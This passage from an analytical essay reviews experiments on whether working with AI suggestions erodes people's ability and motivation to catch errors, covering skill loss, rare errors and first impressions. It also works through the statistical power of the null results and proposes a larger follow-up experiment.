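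The tissue experiments are therefore most relevant to an AI that consistently makes the same kind of error. In the emissions task, if the AI always ignored the rule that figures must cover the whole company, reviewers might learn to ignore it too. Occasional swapped digits would follow no rule that reviewers could learn.

### Skills that people never practised

An AI that is always right can still do harm if people learn less from using it than from doing the work themselves. The trial that comes closest to testing error detection is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), which randomly assigned 52 programmers to write code with or without an AI assistant. All had to use Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant could produce a complete, correct solution to both.

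Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions tested whether they could find and diagnose errors in code, work out what code did, and explain the ideas behind the library. The group that had used AI scored 17 per cent lower (p = 0.010). According to Engineer's Codex, a publication on software engineering, the gap was 4.15 points out of 27, and largest on the debugging questions. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

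The AI had not taught these programmers anything false, so copied errors can't explain the result. Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's advantage to encountering errors and fixing them without help. They also used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. People who mostly asked about concepts, or had the AI explain the code it wrote, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent on the quiz. Those who relied on the AI to write or debug their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent. But participants chose how to use the AI, and splitting 26 people into six patterns leaves only a few in each.

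The debugging questions make this better evidence about finding errors than the tissue experiments, but it concerns a skill that people had not yet acquired. Participants were new to the library and had been told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to stop and learn. An experienced programmer who already knows Trio would have less learning to miss. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, but with 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

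*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a similar result from school mathematics. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), pupils with unrestricted use of generative AI did better in practice but worse on later unaided work than pupils who had no AI. A version designed as a tutor largely removed the harm. This again suggests that how much of the work the AI takes over matters more than whether people use it.

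Two experiments detected no loss of performance after people stopped using AI, though neither tested how well they found errors. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people completed a task with or without an AI assistant and then did a follow-up exercise alone. Those who had used AI did no worse in the exercise, and the less educated among them did modestly better than similar participants who had not used it. The difference for more educated participants was small and could have been due to chance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites Karny and colleagues (2024), who found that AI helped people in a dynamic decision task while they had it but detected neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting benefit.

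Comparisons between people who chose to use AI and people who did not are less informative. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The researchers had randomised the cost of the help, not who received it, so the gap may have arisen because people who found the puzzles hard asked more often.

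### Less effort once the AI is gone

Motivation could fall even among people who have lost no skill. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did jobs such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review, and later worked on another task alone. According to Shen and Tamkin, AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not persist when people worked independently. Wu and colleagues also found that moving from working with AI to working alone left people less interested and more bored. A bored reviewer might check less carefully, but writing an email is quite different from looking for errors, and motivation was self-reported.

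*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) counted how often people skipped problems. In its reading comprehension experiment, 85 people worked with AI before losing it, and 83 never had it. On the last three problems, which everyone did without AI, the AI group solved 76 per cent and the control group 89 per cent. The AI group also skipped more problems, 8 per cent on average.

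Giving up can't explain the whole gap, because people who had used AI also made more mistakes on problems they attempted. Assuming every problem was solved, skipped or answered wrongly, the AI group got 16 per cent wrong. The control group solved 89 per cent, so it got at most 11 per cent wrong. The AI group may have answered carelessly, which would still be a matter of motivation, or had too little practice with the earlier problems.

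### Whether the effects last

In the tissue and programming experiments, people took the unaided test directly after working with the AI. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments followed people only for the next 25 or 40 samples. Their 2026 version of the task took about 13 minutes. In two of the three experiments in the table, mistakes became less frequent as soon as the AI was off. Glickman and Sharot say they do not know how long the bias they found would last.

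*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for much longer. Participants came back three times over four weeks to judge whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the items that the chatbot got wrong. Spotting a fake is similar to catching errors, although the fakes were not suggestions from the AI.

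The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed by 21 percentage points on average. But on the new items that followed, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. People missed more fakes, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed. This looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a greater readiness to believe the news, which should also have raised their accuracy on real items.

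The evidence that people lost a skill is weaker than this suggests. Participants' accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. If they had lost the ability to spot fakes, the loss should have shown up in these scores too. Rani and colleagues suggest that participants became dependent on the chatbot in the short term or grew tired during each session, then partly recovered before the next one.

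The study also had no group without the chatbot, so it can't show that AI caused the decline. People may have grown tired of the task or taken it less seriously by the third session. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

The best-known evidence from working life is an observational study of 19 endoscopists. They found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before an AI tool was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection.

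*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a trial that could separate the AI's effect from such changes. An employer would introduce a checking tool to teams in random order, so that at any time some would have used it for months and others not at all. Periodically, all the teams would look for errors without it. Some teams, also chosen at random, would receive extra training to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents a decline.

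Such a trial would have to be large to detect the decline in the paper's worked example, where the square of d' falls by 0.37 per period. One test with 100 wrong and 100 right cases measures that square only to within about 0.8, so the employer would need many more cases, repeated tests or results pooled across teams.

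## Whether the null results show that there is no effect

A trial that is too small to detect a decline will probably find no significant difference, and an employer could easily take that as proof that AI does no harm. The null results on first impressions could be misread in the same way. In the emissions experiment, people missed later errors about equally often whether the first three suggestions had been right or wrong. Correct early suggestions may not make people less careful. But the experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect, or the early suggestions may not have given people much of an impression of the AI. The effect might also appear only under conditions that an online study with ten tables doesn't provide.

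### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a certain size. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. With two equal groups and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is about

2.8 × SD × √(2 ÷ n)

where n is the number of people in each group and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the number of standard errors that a significant result needs, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives an 80 per cent chance of reaching it.

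Beck and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 2,750 people, and their final sample had about 1,392 per group. Each person had only four scored errors to catch, so individual scores were coarse. A plausible guess at the standard deviation in the share of errors missed is 30 percentage points, and the table applies that guess to three group sizes. The cooking-video experiment had about 55 people for each order, and the emissions experiment had about 348 in each of its eight groups.

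| People per group | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 16.0 points | 11.2 points |
| 348 | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,392 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

The effect of order in the cooking-video experiment was about half a standard deviation, which would be 15 points on the scale used in the emissions experiment. An effect that large would have been about 13 times the standard error in the emissions experiment, so Beck and colleagues could hardly have missed it. A good start therefore had no comparable effect in their experiment.

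Both experiments could have been measuring the same small effect. Suppose a good start really raises the share of errors that people miss by 3 points. An experiment with 55 people per group would then have only about an 8 per cent chance of a significant result. To be significant, the observed difference would have to be at least 11 points, nearly four times the true effect. Significant results in the right direction would average about 14 points, which is close to what Nourani and colleagues found. This doesn't prove that they overestimated the effect, since an experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 15 points about three times in four.

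Small studies can mislead in the other direction too. *Transparent systems, opaque results* compared a more transparent automated aid with an ordinary one. On the eight occasions when the aid recommended the worse manoeuvre, people followed it 60.6 per cent of the time with the transparent version and 51.3 per cent with the ordinary one (p = 0.27). With 56 participants, this result is compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less compliance to 26 points more, so it does not show that transparency is harmless. The Bayes factor was 0.45, which means the data were only about twice as likely if transparency made no difference as if it made one.

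### Ruling out an effect that matters

To show that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the smallest effect worth caring about, called the margin, and then test whether the true difference could be that large in either direction. In practice, they calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies within the margin. (The interval is 90 per cent because the procedure combines two tests, one for each direction, at 5 per cent each.)

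In the emissions experiment, the estimated effect of the opening suggestions on missed errors was close to zero. With the assumed standard deviation, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −1.9 to 1.9 points. The experiment therefore narrowly passes an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points and fails one with a margin of 1 point. With 55 people per group, an estimate of exactly zero would have had an interval from −9.4 to 9.4 points.

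The right margin depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose an office checks 10,000 emissions figures a year and the AI gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If a good start made reviewers miss an extra 2 percentage points of these 500 errors, 10 more would get through. At the £20 per error assumed earlier, they would cost £200 a year, which the office could reasonably ignore. A hospital could not reasonably ignore ten more missed tumours, so it would need a smaller margin. Researchers would need about 15,400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 1-point effect if the true effect were zero.

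In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write that the accuracy of the early suggestions did not "meaningfully" affect performance. A non-significant test can't by itself support this claim about the size of the effect. The interval does support it for the average participant in this task, if 2 points is too little to matter.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about particular kinds of people. First impressions may have mattered more to reviewers who had to type corrections than to those who did not, but the experiment had 80 per cent power to detect this only if the two effects differed by at least about 6 points. Pesenti and colleagues planned their blurred-face experiment to have 82 per cent power to detect a small-to-medium effect, so they could also have missed a smaller one.

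A null result can also come from looking at the wrong measure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Half also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. Their accuracy was 2.2 points higher, which was not a significant difference. Mishra and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of 3.7 points or more, and they treat smaller differences as limits on the size of an effect, not as evidence that there is none.

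People who saw the extra detail followed right advice more often (75 per cent against 70) but rejected wrong advice less often (36 per cent against 42). These two changes partly offset each other, so overall accuracy changed little even though people were worse at catching errors. This objection does not apply to the emissions result, because Beck and colleagues measured missed errors and needless corrections separately and found no meaningful effect on either.

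### Whether people noticed the early errors

The calculations so far assume that the opening suggestions gave the two groups different impressions of the AI. But Beck and colleagues never told participants which suggestions were wrong. Someone who accepted all three wrong suggestions would have thought the AI had started well, just like someone in the other group.

People who do not notice a bad start dilute its measured effect. If a bad start changes behaviour by 5 points among those who notice it and only 60 per cent notice, the average difference between the groups is 3 points. The table shows how much this dilution reduces the power of an experiment with 1,392 people per group.

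| Share who notice | Average effect | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 points | 99% |
| 60% | 3.0 points | 75% |
| 30% | 1.5 points | 26% |

Because the average includes participants who did not notice, the effect could be larger among those who did. With an average effect of up to 1.9 points, the effect among those who noticed could be as large as about 3 points if they were 60 per cent of the group, or about 6 points if they were 30 per cent.

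On the scored tables, people caught about 80 per cent of misread cells and swapped digits, and 31 per cent of violations of the accounting rules. At those rates, almost everyone would have noticed at least one of the three errors in the opening tables if they were misread cells or swapped digits. If all three were violations of the accounting rules, about a third of people would have missed all of them.

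People in the other group also saw errors that were not there. The woman used earlier as the regression's baseline flagged 68 per cent of the wrong suggestions and 37 per cent of the right ones. If she judged the opening tables in the same way, she would have counted about two errors after a bad start and one after a good start, whereas the researchers intended a contrast of three against none. This probably overstates the problem, because the confusing BlackBerry table accounts for many of the false alarms, but the treatment was certainly weaker than intended.

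People can learn something about an AI's accuracy without being told. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Carragher and Hancock (2023) in which people matched faces with help from either a very accurate AI or a much less accurate one. They relied more on the accurate AI even though nobody had told them how accurate it was. Anthis and colleagues also found that the more of ten diagrams people saw an AI fail at, the less they bid for its help, so ten examples can be enough to learn from.

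Feedback may still make a large difference. Kokje and colleagues describe another face-matching experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in which participants first completed a round where every AI prediction was right and they received feedback on their own performance. Afterwards they relied on the AI more, and made more errors when its predictions were wrong. This looks much more like reduced vigilance than anything in the emissions experiment. But to attribute the errors to the good start, we would need to compare these participants with others who saw some wrong predictions in the first round and then faced the same wrong predictions later.

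### When errors are rare

Four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions experiment were wrong. Employers would be unlikely to keep an AI that was wrong this often, and reviewers at work may see dozens of right suggestions for every wrong one. Evidence from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, suggests that reviewers may miss a much larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did.

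Experience offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare. *The message matters* cites an estimate that radiologists miss 20 to 40 per cent of breast cancers at the first screening, and research attributing these misses partly to low prevalence.

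*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, and their threshold rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Professionals and novices did not differ clearly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

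If reviewers are looking for wrong suggestions, the same shift would make them accept more errors when the AI is usually right. Suppose that working with a better AI raises the threshold, c, of the woman in the regression by 0.5 and leaves her sensitivity unchanged. She would then miss 51 per cent of errors instead of 32, and flag 21 per cent of right suggestions instead of 37. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but such a shift could make miss rates lower in an experiment full of errors than in ordinary work.

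Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work by Levari and colleagues in which people became more willing to say that something belonged to a category as examples of it grew rarer. A reviewer who has seen no clear errors for an hour might start to flag figures that look only slightly odd. The paper's own experiments tested how novices and experts identify blast cells, which are cancerous white blood cells. Low prevalence made both groups more reluctant to report a blast cell when they had feedback, but did not significantly change their threshold when they had none. Participants in the emissions experiment had no feedback, so these results give little reason to expect that a run of correct suggestions would change their threshold much.

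Some experiments on rare targets also come close to testing first impressions. Caruso and colleagues describe studies by Wolfe and colleagues that placed short blocks with many targets and feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. The short blocks made people readier to report targets, and this lasted into the next block, when targets were rare again. Seeing frequent errors early on can therefore keep people alert later, at least when they know they are seeing errors.

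Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a related idea on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Their 290 participants looked for blast cells, which appeared in 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. Participants also received feedback on other images mixed in with these. Blast cells appeared in 20 per cent of the feedback images for some participants and 50 per cent for others.

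People whose feedback showed blast cells at the real rate missed about 35 to 40 per cent of the blast cells in the images they had to label. Those whose feedback showed more blast cells missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although both groups labelled images from the same set. Having several people check each image doesn't always help. In earlier data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51.1 per cent of blast cells when only 10 per cent of images contained one, and a majority vote of seven students appeared to do slightly worse than one student.

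None of these people saw AI suggestions. In one of three preregistered face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues showed participants predictions from a real AI that was right about 93 per cent of the time, and varied how often the two faces belonged to different people. The frequency of mismatches biased participants' answers but did not change their overall performance. This suggests that AI advice does not remove the influence of prevalence. However, the experiment varied how often the faces differed, and rare AI errors could have a stronger or weaker influence.

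A first impression might also affect checking when later errors are rare but not when they are frequent. Suppose a reviewer expects the AI to be right 80 per cent of the time, holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten suggestions, and judges every table correctly. After the three opening tables and the seven scored ones, she would put the AI's error rate at 30 per cent if it started well and 45 per cent if it started badly. Both are far above the 16 per cent at which she should start checking for hard errors, so she would check everything either way. If all seven later suggestions had been right, her estimates would have been 10 and 25 per cent, and she would have stopped checking after a good start but not after a bad one.

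### What ten tables cannot show

A first impression could also have mattered briefly and then worn off. If a good start raised the share of errors people missed by 8 percentage points on the first scored table, and the effect halved with each later table, the average effect over seven tables would be only 2.3 points. The experiment would have had about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of that size. Nobody can analyse the first table separately, because there is no record of the tables' order.

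There is some evidence that alertness fades this fast. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that nothing on the screen indicated. People resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task came straight after a visible failure by the agent, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats them as suggestive. If the pattern is real, an experiment that scores seven tables together would mostly measure behaviour after the effect had gone.

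The experiment may have been too short for other effects to build up. Most people finished the ten tables in about nine minutes, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness, or growing annoyance at having to type corrections, might have appeared in a longer task. Participants did speed up, from an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables to 48 on each of the rest. They may have learned how to read the tables, or they may have begun to check less. If a good start caused complacency, people should have sped up more after right suggestions than after wrong ones, so comparing the two groups' times would be a useful test.

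The researchers also regret having no group without AI suggestions. If seeing any AI answer made everyone less careful from the first table, the three opening suggestions might have had little further effect.

### Practised participants and an invented AI

The participants had more experience of online studies than typical office workers. Those recruited through the survey had completed a median of 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, and Pesenti and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 98 per cent on earlier work. Such people have met many attention checks, which are questions that researchers plant to catch careless participants. They may treat an obviously wrong suggestion as another check and stay alert for the next one, however well the AI began. An accountant who reviews suggestions every day doesn't have this reason to expect planted errors.

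This could make online workers less likely than other people to become less vigilant, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The similar results for novices and professionals in visual search are mildly reassuring. Prolific workers also have little to lose from a missed error, which should make them less careful than many professionals, so they may not be more vigilant overall.

The emissions and face experiments also used a fictitious AI. Some participants may have suspected a trick, especially when the AI got three simple tables wrong in a row. Participants who thought the researchers were testing their attention would have checked every table, which would shrink any effect of first impressions. The realistic mistakes in the emissions tables should have reduced this risk.

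What researchers tell participants about an AI can also change the result. In their first experiment, Kokje and colleagues used predictions from the same real AI throughout but described its accuracy as 95 per cent, 70 per cent or unknown. Compared with working alone, people improved most when the accuracy was described as unknown. Inventing an accuracy figure therefore changes the treatment, even if the AI's outputs are genuine.

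Some participants may use chatbots to do the task. Someone who pastes each table into a chatbot and copies its verdict will give the same answers whether the early suggestions were good or bad. If a fifth of participants did this, a 5-point effect among the rest would appear as 4 points overall. People have less reason to use a chatbot when the task needs only a click than when it asks for an essay, but the emissions experiment did nothing to prevent it. Chatbot use was less likely in the face experiments, because participants had six seconds per image, and those experiments also found little effect of early errors. Chatbot use is therefore unlikely to fully explain the null results.

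### An experiment that could settle the question

*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* used a design that could serve as a template. People classified vessels with the help of an automated aid. For the first 40 decisions the aid was right 90 per cent of the time in one group and 60 per cent in the other, which gave people far more evidence of its reliability than three tables would. For the next 80 it was right 75 per cent of the time in both groups, and the researchers did not announce the change.

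An experiment of this kind on emissions tables could use 40 opening tables and 120 scored ones. The AI would be wrong on 12 of the scored tables, or 10 per cent. Some AIs err less often than this at work, but a lower rate would leave too few errors to count. Six groups of about 1,000 people would cover the main possibilities.

| Group | Opening 40 suggestions | Feedback on opening tables |
|---|---|---|
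| Good start | All right | Yes |
| Steady | 4 wrong | Yes |
| Bad start | 16 wrong | Yes |
| Good start, no feedback | All right | No |
| Bad start, no feedback | 16 wrong | No |
| No AI | None | Yes |

All five groups with AI would see the same suggestions on the 120 scored tables, without feedback. Comparing the good-start and bad-start groups with the steady group would show whether early success by the AI makes people less alert to errors and whether early failure makes them more alert. The groups that also had no feedback earlier would show whether either effect depends on people knowing which suggestions were wrong. For each table, people with AI would accept its figure or type another, and people without AI would find the figure themselves, so researchers could compare the groups with AI to people working alone.

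With 12 errors per person instead of four, individual scores would be less coarse, and their standard deviation should fall from 30 points to about 23. By the earlier formulas, 1,000 people per group would then give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 3-point effect if a good start made no difference, and a slightly higher chance of detecting the effect if a good start raised the share of errors missed by 3 points. The researchers should register the 3-point margin in advance.

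The software would record the order of the tables and put one error at a random place in every block of ten. The study could then detect an effect that faded within the first block, if it was at least 6 points. Participants would have to click to open each table, which would show whether they had stopped looking. After the opening phase, a random half would estimate the AI's accuracy. Their answers would show whether the two starts had created different impressions, and whether people were checking less than their own estimates justified. The other half would not see the question, in case it prompted people to check more.

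Researchers would not need to deceive participants about the outputs. Mishra and colleagues used genuine advice from a language model and selected car listings so that the advice was right exactly 75 per cent of the time. Researchers could choose emissions tables in the same way and tell participants that the selection did not represent the AI's usual accuracy. Running part of the study in a supervised room would show whether chatbot use or distractions at home had affected the results.

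At the pace of the original participants, the 160 tables would take a little over two hours. Paying 6,000 people at Beck and colleagues' rate per table would cost just under £190,000. Recruiting that many accountants or radiologists is unrealistic. A parallel study with 150 professionals per group could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It could show whether professionals respond very differently from online workers, but it could not rule out a small effect.
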